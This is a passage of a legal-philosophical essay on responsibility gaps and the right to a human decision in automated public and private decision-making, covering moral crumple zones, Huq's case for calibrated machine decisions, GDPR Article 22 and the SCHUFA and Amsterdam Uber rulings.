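Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a gap. He regards responsibility as a flexible practice that people can extend to new technologies. Kiener thinks the problem is too much responsibility, because many people are responsible for the harm an AI system causes and it is hard to deal with so many. In the benefit case, an employer filed wages under the wrong number, engineers trained a model that treated the filing as correct, a manager bought it and an official set the threshold. If each is partly responsible, each can also refer the woman to the next, so she will see a gap even if Kiener is right that there is none in theory.

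Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), asks those who believe in the gap to say more precisely when it occurs and why it would be bad. People already live with harms for which nobody is to blame. Matthias says that if a technician steering a rover from Earth loses it in a sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society shares the cost. But nobody chose the sandstorm. The agency chose its fraud system and saves money by using it, so it owes the claimant something even if no individual there deserves blame.

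Others accept the gap and propose to fill it by agreement. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. Ministers do something similar when they resign over their officials' mistakes. Sparrow's worry about unfair punishment is weaker here because the signatory volunteered. But signing would not enable her to tell the dead soldiers' relatives why the aircraft attacked, which Sparrow thought they were also owed.

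### Paying, being punished and giving reasons

The blank check would meet only some demands, because "responsible" has several meanings. *Liability* determines who pays for the harm. *Accountability* determines who faces a sanction for it, such as a fine, dismissal or public blame. *Answerability* is the duty to give reasons to the person harmed.

Someone can be liable for a decision that no person made. Many legal systems make the producer of a defective product pay without proof that anyone was careless, and a legislature could make the agency compensate the woman on the same basis. But a badly drafted liability rule can encourage human review in name only. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) describes an EU proposal on AI liability, since withdrawn, that excluded systems in which a human played a role. This gave organisations an incentive to say that a person was involved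 without explaining what that person did.

Accountability requires someone at fault, because it is unjust to punish people for what they could neither control nor foresee. But the fault can lie outside the individual decision. A manager who bought the system without testing it, or who ignored forty complaints about mixed-up insurance numbers, had control and knowledge. If everyone took reasonable care and the system still made a mistake, nobody deserves a sanction, just as nobody does when a careful surgeon loses a patient. Accountability therefore requires people in charge of the system, but they do not have to make each decision themselves.

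Answerability is harder to secure. The agency's director can tell the woman why it uses a system that makes such mistakes, but she may also ask why the agency concluded that she was cheating. If a fixed rule stopped the payment, an official can state the rule and the two income figures. If a learned model stopped it, nobody ever believed that she was cheating, so nobody can give her reasons for that belief. An engineer may be able to work out which data raised her score, but that does not explain why anyone was justified in treating her as a cheat.

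Only someone who has examined her file can say "I stopped your money because of this" and change his mind when she replies. Of the three, answerability therefore most plausibly requires a human decider. But an official could examine the file after the system has acted, then defend the decision as his own or withdraw it. That would be enough if the agency could still undo the harm. It would be too late for the soldiers in Sparrow's example, and partly too late for a family whose landlord had already evicted them. So the case for having a person decide beforehand is strongest where the harm is hardest to reverse.

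### What happens to the people who stop deciding

Susienka's first argument was about the recognition respect a judge owes a defendant, and her second is about the judge and the citizens she acts for. Someone who has to apply a law to a defendant also has to face whether the law and its penalty are right. Susienka draws on the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who holds that in a free society any statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. She cites the Americans who defied the Fugitive Slave Act and juries that acquit because they think a law unjust. A system that predicts how a court would rule cannot raise that question. She thinks people who hand over grave decisions become less capable of such judgement, which undermines their own dignity.

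The part about citizens comes from the American philosopher John Dewey. In "Democracy and Educational Administration" (1937), he wrote that every mature person must take part in forming the values by which people live together, both for the good of society and for their own development. He thought that people who feel shut out lose their sense of "effective responsibility". Susienka acknowledges that the exclusion Dewey described was not primarily technological, but she fears the same result if AI systems infer what people want from their data and then act for them, because people may stop seeing their institutions' actions as their own. She suggests that a 2021 poll, in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI, may reflect mistrust between people as well as confidence in machines.

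Susienka's prediction about citizens is empirical, but she supports it with an analogy rather than evidence that automation has had this effect. Her argument also fits some decision-makers better than others. A juror deliberating for three days on a murder charge is doing roughly what Dewey had in mind, but a caseworker confirming his two-hundredth flag of the day is not. Citizens who debate which decisions to automate, as she wants, exercise effective responsibility even if they decide to automate many.

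John Danaher takes nearly the opposite view in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, arguing that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. Some choices are tragic because whoever makes them must sacrifice something important, as when a doctor has one intensive-care bed and two patients who need it. People who make such choices may suffer for years, and a machine could spare them by making the choice instead. Susienka thinks a decision of this kind ought to weigh on someone. Both agree that the burden is real, but they disagree about whether anyone is better off because a doctor carries it.

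Two American law professors, Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, offer another democratic argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They expect the claim that humans catch machines' errors to weaken as the technology improves, so they look for a reason for human judgment that does not depend on accuracy. They argue that in a democracy, those who judge should be open to being judged in the same way. A juror who convicts her neighbour of assault could one day be on trial herself, with him on the jury. Knowing this gives her a reason to take care and makes the verdict something citizens do to one another as equals. A machine cannot go to prison or lose a benefit, so it cannot change places with the person it judges.

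Human institutions often fail this test too. An official who rejects asylum claims in her own country will never have to seek asylum there. A well-paid judge is unlikely to claim income support, although he could if he lost everything, and perhaps that possibility is enough. A critic could also say that reversibility already exists between claimants and the people who set up the fraud system, since a minister who approved it would be scored like anyone else if she became poor. This reply works well for a fixed rule, which its designers chose and might have to live under. It works less well for a learned model, whose designers are harder to call the real judges because nobody wrote the rule it applies.

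### The moral crumple zone

Each of these arguments for a human decider assumes that the person really decides. If she does not, adding her may only change who takes the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied accidents in which people blamed an operator who had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash, whereas in a "moral crumple zone" the nearest human absorbs the blame and the technology keeps its reputation.

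One of her cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off the emergency pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers attributed the accident to human error. The operators had made a grave mistake, but a relief valve had also jammed open and was letting the cooling water drain away. The control room had no instrument that showed the water level directly, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. The plant's managers had known for weeks about trouble with the clogged pipe that set off the accident, and they had kept the reactor running.

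In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot had disconnected, and a junior pilot had raised the nose when he needed to lower it. Once the angle became too steep, the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning started again. American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that ice could block the sensors and had begun to replace them, but this aircraft still had the old ones.

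Under American rules, the pilot in command remains directly responsible for the aircraft, no matter how much of the flying the computer does. Regulators also treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can be considered to have failed. Elish adds that pilots lose skills when automation does most of the flying, which gives some support to Susienka's fear that people who stop making decisions become worse at making them.

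The same pattern appeared after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber's software had failed to recognise her, and Volvo's built-in automatic braking did not work while Uber's system was driving. Within days, the local police chief suggested Uber was probably not at fault and the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company. The driver, who had been looking down before the crash, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

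People do not always blame the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have seen that anything was wrong, and investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the public heard of the accidents, nearly two years after the first. Elish infers that operators are most at risk of blame when an accident becomes public at once. They are also at risk when they can see that something is wrong but lack the information or authority to correct it.

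She chose her cases to explain an idea, so they do not show how often this happens. She also says that automation has made flying safer overall. Reporters rarely cover wrongly stopped benefits, but an agency can use an official as a crumple zone in a disciplinary hearing as well as in the press. Wilson and colleagues call language about human involvement "humanwashing" when it serves mainly to make a system look good. They quote the researcher Ben Green, who warned in 2022 that policies requiring human oversight allow agencies to adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability for any harms that result".

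### Thirty seconds

After her payments stop, the woman in the benefit case applies again. The system recommends refusal because of the same mistaken wages, and the agency's rules require an official to approve the refusal. The official opens the file, sees the score and clicks "approve" after thirty seconds.

The reviewer had control in the sense that she could have clicked "reject". Matthias also requires that a responsible person be able to decide freely among suitable alternatives. If her manager expects nine hundred decisions in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, she has thirty seconds for each file. If a rejection requires five minutes of written justification, it takes the time she has for ten other files. She could have saved this claimant, but she did not have time to give every claimant that much attention.

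What she could have known depends on what her screen showed. If it showed only the score, she could not have discovered that the wages belonged to someone else. If it showed the employer's address, four hundred kilometres from the claimant's home, she might have noticed, but most people working at that speed would miss it. Either way, she knew she had not examined the file.

She therefore deserves little blame for the wrongful refusal, and none if she saw only the score. She fairly deserves blame for approving a decision as though she had considered it. That is a lesser fault than mistaking an honest woman for a cheat, and it is smaller still if she would have lost her job for working more slowly. If she had already told her manager that nobody could examine a file in thirty seconds, she would deserve almost no blame.

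The same thirty seconds would count against her under better working conditions. If she had twenty files that day, full access to the wage records and a manager who welcomed rejections, she chose not to look. Like the driver who shut his eyes, she could have known, so she is to blame for the refusal as well as for the careless approval.

In the first version, the official's manager meets both conditions better than she does. He set the target and could have calculated how long it left for each file. He could foresee that officials would approve some wrong refusals without reading them, though he did not know that this claimant would suffer. The agency may still discipline the official and describe the refusal as human error. The claimant would then have someone to blame, but if she asked the official why the agency had refused her, the official could truthfully say only that the system had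 recommended it and that she had been given thirty seconds to decide.

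## The case for better decisions instead of human ones

An agency whose officials approve refusals in thirty seconds could give those officials more time, or it could spend the money on a more accurate system and do without them. The American law professor Aziz Huq leans towards the second option in what is probably the most thorough argument against a right to a human decision.

Huq argues that a right to a human decision must mean more than human involvement, because people choose the data, the goal and the design of every learned model. If any human contribution were enough, every fraud-detection system would already comply. The right makes sense only if it requires someone to judge the case after the machine has classified the person affected. Huq then limits the question to decisions in which the state gives people benefits or imposes burdens on them, and in which machine learning could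 plausibly work because officials make the same decision often and have records of past cases. Many questions that courts settle at trial do not fit this description, but welfare claims and predictions for bail or sentencing do. He tests four possible reasons why the state would owe people a human judgement in such cases.

### Fewer mistakes overall

Huq thinks machines usually make fewer mistakes than people at tasks both can perform, which would remove the simplest reason for preferring a human decision. He is judging them by their errors across all cases, and American due process requires only a procedure that keeps those errors at an acceptable level. Courts have avoided promising anyone the correct answer, though a woman whom the state has wrongly refused may feel she had a right to it. They convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt, for example, knowing that this standard will send some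 innocent people to prison. In one study Huq cites, about 20 per cent of the defendants whom judges had released in domestic violence cases offended again, and the researchers estimated that relying on a model would have halved that figure.

Huq is more troubled by errors that fall mainly on one group, such as a poor minority. But he doesn't think caseworkers are the solution, because they can produce the same inequality and make more mistakes.

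This argument assumes an accurate system, and some are terrible. Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, which makes the same argument, describes MiDAS, a system that Michigan introduced in 2013 to handle unemployment claims. Over about two years it flagged 40,195 claims as fraudulent, and roughly 85 per cent of them, some 34,000, were not. Michigan fines people heavily for this kind of fraud, and the agency's revenue rose from $3 million to $69 million. When staff worked with the system, about 44 per cent of the accusations were false, which the essay calls little better than flipping a coin. Still, unless the staff simply had easier cases, their involvement roughly halved the rate of false accusations, which would have mattered a great deal to the people accused. People are therefore more accurate in some settings and machines in others. That is enough for Huq, since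 a general right to a human decision would require people to be better in general.

### Taking part

Many people want a part in decisions about them even if it won't change the result. American law seems to protect this interest by letting defendants represent themselves, however badly they do it. Huq thinks this is weak evidence, because most defendants instead use the related right to choose a lawyer, who then speaks for them. In his view, the law mainly protects the choice of a representative. He also doubts that human procedures are easier to follow than automated ones, since a defendant with no legal training may find a criminal court as baffling as an algorithm.

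Huq then argues that concern for dignity can favor automated decisions. People who ask for recognition respect assume that a human is more likely to show it, but a claimant in a busy welfare office may have to expose her failings to a powerful stranger who dislikes her. A machine would spare her that. Huq suspects that the wish for a human decision-maker is close to a matter of taste, and that our children may not share it.

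The surveys described earlier mostly found the opposite, that job applicants felt less respected by an AI. But welfare claimants face more stigma and may have more to gain from a machine that doesn't judge them. If some claimants would feel better treated by a machine and others by a caseworker, that is a reason to let each of them choose through a right to opt out.

A defendant may also want a human judge because a human can show mercy. Huq answers that nobody is entitled to mercy, so the hope of it cannot support a right. That does not seem to follow, because a prisoner with no right to a pardon can still have a right to ask for one and to have somebody consider the request.

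### Giving reasons

Taking part matters in a more practical way when the person affected knows something the decision-maker doesn't. Huq takes his example from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. The authorities denied Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, federal housing assistance after she failed an automated background check that gathered data from the web. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into the result. Her case closely resembles that of the woman whose benefit stopped because of someone else's wages, and is the hardest for Huq to answer.

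Huq replies that reviewers introduce mistakes as well as removing them. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that judges no longer had to follow the federal sentencing guidelines, which work like a very simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. He also cites research in which probation officers made predictions worse by overriding them. The sentencing figures show that judges disagreed more, which is unfair to defendants who drew a harsh judge, but not that sentences became worse on average. Huq concedes in a footnote that disparities alone do not prove an arrangement flawed.

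He adds that the law often fixes in advance which facts count, as a speed limit does, and a reviewer then has no use for any others. This is a good answer to a claimant who wants an exception, but not to Taylor, who could accept the list of relevant facts and still say the machine got one of them wrong.

Huq mainly replies that correcting one file leaves the fault in the system, so an agency with limited money would do more good by testing and repairing the system for everyone. He argues that a mistake about someone like Taylor is not in itself a legal or moral wrong, just as a wrongful conviction does not prove that the reasonable-doubt standard is unjust. In his view, she was wronged only if the system that classified her was defective. But courts that tolerate some wrongful convictions also hear appeals from the people they convict. An audit next year would also come too late for someone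 who cannot pay this month's rent because of an error.

### Who appeals

Huq expects problems even if only people whom the machine has refused may ask for a review, because those who ask may not be those it wrongly refused. He thinks money, education and social class will do more to determine who appeals than whether the refusal was wrong, and he doubts that reviewers can reliably tell honest appellants from skilful liars. The essay in Psyche applies this to 2020, when the International Baccalaureate cancelled its final exams because of the pandemic and estimated students' grades partly from data on earlier years. Wealthy parents are better placed than poor ones to contest a low grade, whether or not their child deserved it.

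Appeals can increase the number of errors. Suppose software gives 1,000 pupils a low grade, and 200 of them deserved a better one. Three hundred pupils appeal, and the reviewers judge each appeal correctly 80 per cent of the time. If fewer than 60 of those 300 pupils deserved a better grade, the reviewers would be expected to wrongly raise more grades than they correct.

| Who appeals | Wrong grades corrected | Fair grades wrongly raised | Wrong grades afterwards |
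|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| 150 wronged pupils and 150 others | 120 | 30 | 110 |
| 30 wronged pupils and 270 others | 24 | 54 | 230 |

The reviewers are equally accurate in the last two rows, and only the mix of appellants differs. If a share q of appellants have a good case, and reviewers decide good and bad cases alike correctly with probability r, appeals reduce errors when qr > (1 − q)(1 − r). This simplifies to q > 1 − r, which means the share of appellants with a good case must be larger than the share of appeals that reviewers get wrong.

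This makes Huq's objection stronger as machines improve. If a system is right about 98 per cent of the people it refuses, and a random sample of them appeal, reviewers must be right more than 98 per cent of the time to reduce the number of errors. Almost any review would help with a system as bad as MiDAS. If a typical sample of the people it accused had appealed, reviewers who were right only one time in five would still have reduced the number of errors.

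An error count also treats all errors as equally bad. In the last row, appeals would still be worthwhile if an unfairly low grade counted as more than 2.25 times as bad as an unfairly high one (54 divided by 24). Many people would similarly give more weight to a family's lost income than to a fraudster's undeserved payment. Huq stresses that errors in the other direction also harm people. A wrongly released defendant may commit a violent crime, and money that goes to a cheat cannot go to someone in need.

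The remaining objection is that appeals are unfair because they mainly help the well-off. The Psyche essay warns that if the software already favours richer schools, individual appeals will widen the gap, and it recommends compulsory audits or an ombudsman instead. Helping poorer families to appeal would also narrow the gap, and the essay acknowledges that an advocacy group might do this. Unequal use of appeals is therefore as much a reason to redesign them as to abolish them.

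### Reasons, individuals and power

A third ground for the right is that the state should have reasons for what it does to people and should judge them as individuals, regardless of what they want or know. Huq replies that officials often act without giving reasons, as the Supreme Court does when it declines to hear a case. He adds that a learned model does embody reasons, which its designers supplied when they chose its goal and its data. But those reasons, like the ones an agency's director could give, do not explain why the agency suspected this claimant.

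Huq accepts part of the complaint about individual treatment. Evidence about a group, such as the fraud rate in the block of flats discussed earlier, does not depend on what the accused did. Huq thinks such evidence is good enough for a prediction, but that punishment based on it fails to deter.

Huq does not think this gives anyone a right, because deterrence is the state's interest and most official uses of machine learning predict the future. But innocent people also have an interest in being able to avoid punishment by behaving well. And when a system flags someone for benefit fraud, the claim is about the past, so by Huq's own reasoning it requires better evidence about that person than a bail prediction does.

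The remaining argument for human decisions is social. Machines make state power easier to use, so governments may use it more often, for instance by sending out drones that kill without an operator. Machines also strengthen the organisations that already hold the most data, whereas human judges keep the law open to change. Huq takes these worries seriously but thinks an individual right would do little about them, because scattered and vulnerable people would have to use it. People often trade away their privacy rights for small rewards. This objection is persuasive against rights to contest and opt out of automated decisions, but less so against banning machines from a whole class of decisions, since a ban on autonomous drones would work without anyone having to complain.

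### What he still leaves to people

Huq would keep machines out of decisions where officials lack adequate data, or where nothing measurable corresponds to what they want to know, as critics say of software that rates teachers. He also excludes what he calls in his introduction "ethical or otherwise morally charged judgments".

That last exclusion could cover many decisions. A bail model may estimate that a defendant has a 20 per cent chance of missing his trial, but someone must still decide whether that justifies jailing a man who has not been convicted. If the law also requires the judge to consider his children and the strength of the evidence, the whole decision is morally charged. The same is true of many sentencing decisions and of decisions to take a child from her parents. Huq could reply that a legislature can settle the moral question once, by fixing a threshold, and let the machine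 apply it. That would work better for a rule about declared income than for a decision to imprison someone.

Huq's opponents therefore get much of what they want in practice, but for a different reason. In 2020, Huq excluded machines because he thought they could not settle moral questions, and said this would hold until someone found a way for them to do so. A language model passed the American bar exam three years later, which makes a limit based on what machines can't do look less permanent. An opponent who thinks people are owed a human judge would keep the exclusion even if the machine reasoned well.

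### What calibration promises

Instead of a human decision, Huq tentatively proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. Statisticians write the definition of calibration given earlier as a formula. If S is the score, and Y is 1 when the predicted event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then for every score s,

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s.

Suppose a bank's system gives each of 1,000 loan applicants a default risk of 0.2. If the system is calibrated, about 200 of them would default if given a loan. A bank that refuses all 1,000 avoids about 200 bad loans and turns away about 800 people who would have repaid.

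If a score is calibrated, about 200 of every 1,000 applicants given a 0.2 risk of default will default. The bank can weigh the loss on those 200 loans against the profit on the other 800, knowing that some of the people it refuses would have repaid. But the score does not identify which 200 will default, or establish whether refusing the rest is acceptable. A calibrated score may not even be useful. If 10 per cent of all applicants default, a program that gives everyone 0.1 is perfectly calibrated but does not help the bank decide whom to refuse.

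An average can also hide differences between groups. Perhaps 500 of the applicants live in a town where 50 will default, and the other 500 in a town where 150 will. The score of 0.2 is right for all 1,000 together but twice as high as it should be for the first town.

Requiring calibration within each group would fix this but still leave the error rates unequal. Suppose the bank lends to everyone who scores 0.2 and refuses everyone who scores 0.6. Half of the 1,000 applicants in group A score 0.6, against 100 of the 1,000 in group B, and the scores are accurate for both groups. The bank then refuses 200 of the 600 people in group A who would repay, or a third, and 40 of the 760 in group B, or about 5 per cent. Mathematicians have shown that such conflicts are almost unavoidable. Huq treats them as a problem of equity, which more accuracy won't solve.

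Calibration can be hard to check. A bank that refuses everyone with a given score never learns how many would have repaid. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2024) raises a related difficulty about predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend. The prediction influences his sentence, and what happens to him in prison influences whether he reoffends, so the system helps to bring about the result that officials would use to test it.

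Huq uses "well-calibrated" more loosely than statisticians do. He means, at a minimum, that a system does not rely on flawed training data and meets the usual standards of its industry. He also wants the right to a well-calibrated machine decision to include due process, privacy and equality. This fills some of the gaps, though he leaves most of the detail for later work. If due process includes the chance to tell a person that the wages on your file are someone else's, the right he proposes may include a right to human review.

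### From accepting machines to demanding them

In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, Cary Coglianese, another American law professor, endorses Huq's reasoning. He thinks governments should use whichever decides better, the person or the machine, and expects that people may one day claim a right to a machine decision. Some claimants now wait years for an official to reach their case. He also mentions eBay's automated system for settling disputes. People who use it are more likely to return to the site than customers who never had a dispute. eBay is a doubtful model, because a claimant who dislikes her benefit agency cannot switch to another. The delays are a better argument, because a human decision that comes three years late may be of very little use.

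Solove and Matsumi argue that machines do something different from people when they decide, so machines won't necessarily decide well just because people decide badly. They name Coglianese and Lobel among the optimists who make that inference. A machine gives most weight to what it can count, they argue, and this changes the decision it was meant to improve. Whether someone committed a crime has a correct answer, but how long he should spend in prison may not, since that depends on what punishment is for. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher John Tasioulas (2023) makes a similar complaint about claims that algorithms outperform judges on bail. Such claims cover only the risk that a defendant will abscond or reoffend, and omit considerations such as the effect on his dependants.

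Defenders of algorithms also value their consistency. Tasioulas repeats an example from the American asylum system, where one judge admitted 5 per cent of applicants and another admitted 88 per cent. He thinks some variation reflects reasonable disagreement about values. Solove and Matsumi add that one bias applied to everyone can do more damage than the scattered biases of many people. Both points are fair, but if the two judges heard similar cases, neither comes close to justifying a gap of 83 percentage points.

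In *Robophobia*, Andrew Woods argues that people distrust machines more than they should. Patients prefer a human diagnosis even after hearing that the computer's is more reliable. After a fatal crash, Arizona's governor shut down Uber's self-driving programme, though crashes with human drivers killed 1,010 people in the state in 2018. A comparison per mile would be fairer, since human drivers covered far more miles. Woods's evidence about patients is stronger, though he accepts that people may gain something from a doctor who treats them with dignity.

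Tasioulas would challenge this view. He cites a psychologist who found that offenders preferred a human judge to an algorithm even when they knew that the judge might make more mistakes. This preference is a bias if they want only the correct sentence. If they also want somebody to answer for it, they are accepting a risk of more mistakes to get something they value, and Tasioulas thinks they are right to value it.

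Lobel goes further than the others. Her "automation rights" would let people demand AI where it outperforms humans, oblige organisations to use it, and sometimes forbid anyone to intervene. She points out that airliners may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if the autopilot is in control. Solove and Matsumi also use an aviation example, but they argue that while accuracy is what we want when a plane lands, criminal sentencing and college admissions involve other values as well.

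Some of Lobel's examples are easier to accept than her general rule. One is the automatic clearing of criminal records for people who are entitled to it but never manage to apply. They don't need protection from the machine, because it only gives them what they are legally owed. Another is software that helped caseworkers investigate child abuse, which is evidence for decision support, not for removing the caseworkers. Forbidding human intervention is hardest to defend where the affected person has information that the system lacks, as Catherine Taylor did.

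Jeremias Adams-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, agrees with the critics that the right has failed in all its aims, from accurate decisions to the protection of dignity. But to protect human agency, he would involve people before, after and above the automated process, not only within it. For the benefit agency, this could mean letting claimants' groups help decide what the system may do, giving claimants a way to contest its results, and having someone supervise the system as a whole. Tasioulas counts an appeal from a machine to a person as one form of the right to a human decision. By that definition, involving people after the decision would preserve part of the right that Adams-Prassl says has failed.

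### When accuracy is equal

Tasioulas is responding to people who would evaluate an AI judge by its results alone. One of them, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, would accept an AI judge if its written judgments persuaded a panel of lawyers as often as a human judge's did. Tasioulas supposes that an AI can pass this test and asks what would still be missing.

He first considers explanation. A defendant is owed the reasons that actually produced the decision, and those reasons must be of the right kind. An image program once learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the picture, so it gave right answers for the wrong reasons. But human judges can also give reasons that are not their real ones, and the difference between judges and machines could narrow if engineers make machines more transparent.

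Tasioulas's other two points do not depend on engineering. A judge who sends someone to prison can take responsibility for it, whereas the people who built an AI judge are responsible only in a remote and diffuse way. And when one person judges another, each can recognise the other as someone who reasons and acts on reasons, which he calls solidarity. For example, a judge who, out of mercy, shortens a sentence because the offender had an abusive childhood may be thinking that she could have ended up in his place. A machine could reach the same shorter sentence, but not through that thought.

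Many real judges and caseworkers do not offer these goods. Tasioulas replies that we can at least hope for them from a person, but that hope does little for a claimant whose caseworker never opens her file. He does not say how much accuracy he would give up for these goods. He accepts that they may lose their value if human decisions are systematically wrong, and suggests that a society might reserve enough important decisions for people without reserving all of them.

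Suppose that the fraud system and the caseworkers make equally few mistakes, at the same cost. Huq sees no reason to entitle the claimant to a caseworker, provided that somebody audits the system. Solove and Matsumi could accept comparing error rates for fraud, which has a right answer, but would deny that the comparison makes sense for a prison sentence. Tasioulas thinks that when the stakes are high enough, the claimant is owed a decision from someone who can answer to her for it. Huq regards her wish for such a decision as a preference that the agency may decline to satisfy.

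## When the law treats a decision as fully automated

In the European Union, an agency does not always have the freedom that Huq would give it to do without caseworkers. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions however accurate they are. It gives people a "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" when the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way, and it then lists three exceptions. An organisation can find out where it stands by asking five questions:

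1. Is there a decision about a person?
2. Does the decision rest solely on automated processing?
3. Does it have legal or similarly significant effects for that person?
4. Does an exception apply, because the decision is necessary for a contract with her, because a law authorises it, or because she has explicitly consented?
5. Are the required safeguards in place?

Article 22 applies only if the first three answers are yes. When it applies, the organisation acts unlawfully unless the last two answers are also yes.

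The wording suggests a right that people have to claim, which is how Shany reads the similar rule in the 1995 directive. But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice called the current rule a prohibition in principle, which an organisation can break even if nobody has objected. That reading helps a claimant who had no chance to object because she learned of the decision a week after her money stopped.

### The benefit case, step by step

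Stopping the woman's payments is a decision, and if the software cancelled the transfer by itself, the decision was solely automated. It also had a legal effect. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, gave the denial of a social benefit as an example of such an effect in its 2018 guidelines.

Private decisions are harder to classify, because a bank that refuses a loan usually does not change the applicant's legal position. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of decisions whose effects are still serious enough to count: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. The Working Party added decisions that affect access to health services or education. It thought that most targeted advertising would not have such serious effects, but that some might. For example, someone in financial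 difficulty who keeps seeing advertisements for high-interest loans may take one and end up deeper in debt.

The agency now needs an exception. It can't use the one for contracts because it has no contract with the claimant. It could ask for her explicit consent, but consent under the GDPR must be free, and hers would not be if refusing meant losing her rent money. The remaining exception is an EU or national law that authorises the automated decision and lays down suitable measures to protect her rights. The GDPR's preamble mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as a purpose for which legislators might do this, but the agency must be able to point to the specific provision. If its system also used data about her health, the agency would need either her explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

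For decisions made under a contract or with consent, Article 22 requires that people at least be able to obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the outcome. If a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards.

A separate directive with a similar rule covers criminal justice, so the GDPR would not apply to the sentence that a computer gave Ben.

An agency that finds these requirements burdensome can instead put a caseworker between the score and the payment and argue that the decision no longer rests *solely* on automated processing. If the argument succeeds, Article 22 no longer applies, and the agency doesn't need a law that permits it to automate the decision. It would still have other duties, including those under the rest of the GDPR and, for high-risk systems, the rule on human oversight in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. Courts have considered two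 versions of this argument. In one, a company produces the score and says that somebody else makes the decision. In the other, the same company produces the score and makes the decision, but says that its staff decide.

### A score that another firm follows

Lenders in Germany often ask SCHUFA, a large private credit agency, how likely a customer is to repay. SCHUFA compares the customer's records with those of people who have similar characteristics and sends back a probability score. In Court of Justice case C-634/21, a lender had turned down an applicant, known as OQ, after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and delete entries that OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA supplied the score and a general outline of its method. It withheld the factors behind the score and their weights as a trade secret, and said it only informed lenders, who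 took the decisions themselves.

The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. OQ sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether calculating such a score could itself be an automated decision.

If SCHUFA's score could not itself count as a decision, Article 22 might have protected nobody. SCHUFA would have said that it had decided nothing, and the lender would have said that one of its employees had made the decision. OQ would also have had trouble finding out what had gone wrong. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of a solely automated decision, but SCHUFA would not have had to provide it, and the lender could not have done so because SCHUFA had never told the lender how the score worked.

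In its December 2023 ruling, the court noted that the GDPR does not define "decision" and read the word broadly enough to cover the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated profiling. To assess the score's effects, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's statement that in practice a bank almost always refuses a consumer whose score is too low. They concluded that SCHUFA itself takes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a third party "draws strongly" in entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. They said a narrower reading would let companies circumvent Article 22 and leave a gap in legal protection.

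SCHUFA therefore needed an exception of its own. The Court of Justice left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German credit-scoring law provided a valid one.

The judgment prevents the gap that SCHUFA's argument would have opened, but it makes the status of a score depend on how others use it. A score is a decision when a lender follows it almost automatically, but the same score may not be one when another lender treats it as a minor factor. SCHUFA cannot tell from its own records how much weight a lender gave a score. After the judgment, it said that most of its customers considered the score important but not decisive on its own.

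The court also did not say how strongly a decision must draw on a score to count as fully automated. The rate at which people follow a score is an obvious measure, but the same rate can result from careful or poor review. Suppose an agency's system flags 1,000 claimants and its caseworkers confirm 980 of the flags, or 98 per cent. If a later audit finds that 20 of the 1,000 flags were wrong, the caseworkers may have examined every file and caught every mistake. If it finds that 200 were wrong, they let at least 180 mistakes through.

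It is also uncertain how far the ruling extends to public benefits, because the court was asked about contracts. Its concern about circumvention would apply equally if a benefit agency bought scores from a credit bureau and stopped payments whenever the scores were bad. The concern applies less well to software that the agency runs itself, or that a supplier runs on its instructions, because the agency is then responsible for both the score and the stopped payment and can be asked to explain both. Whether the law treats the decision as fully automated then depends on whether the agency's caseworkers play any part in it.

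### The reviewers in Kraków

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal addressed that question in April 2023, in one of three rulings on ride-hailing companies it issued that day. Four Uber drivers had lost access to their accounts after Uber's systems flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber said that specialist employees in its Kraków office had reviewed the cases, and in 2021 a lower court had accepted that this review made the decisions human.

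The appeal judges, however, held that Uber had failed to show that its employees' involvement was much more than a symbolic act. Uber had not explained what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers in person before deciding. The court counted the lack of proof against Uber, which could have provided it if its staff had kept a record of examining the evidence. The drivers could hardly have proved what the reviewers in Poland had done.

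This is close to the standard in the Working Party's 2018 guidelines, which required meaningful oversight rather than "a token gesture", by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The Conseil d'État had asked for much the same in 2014. A company lost a case in Amsterdam over this requirement.

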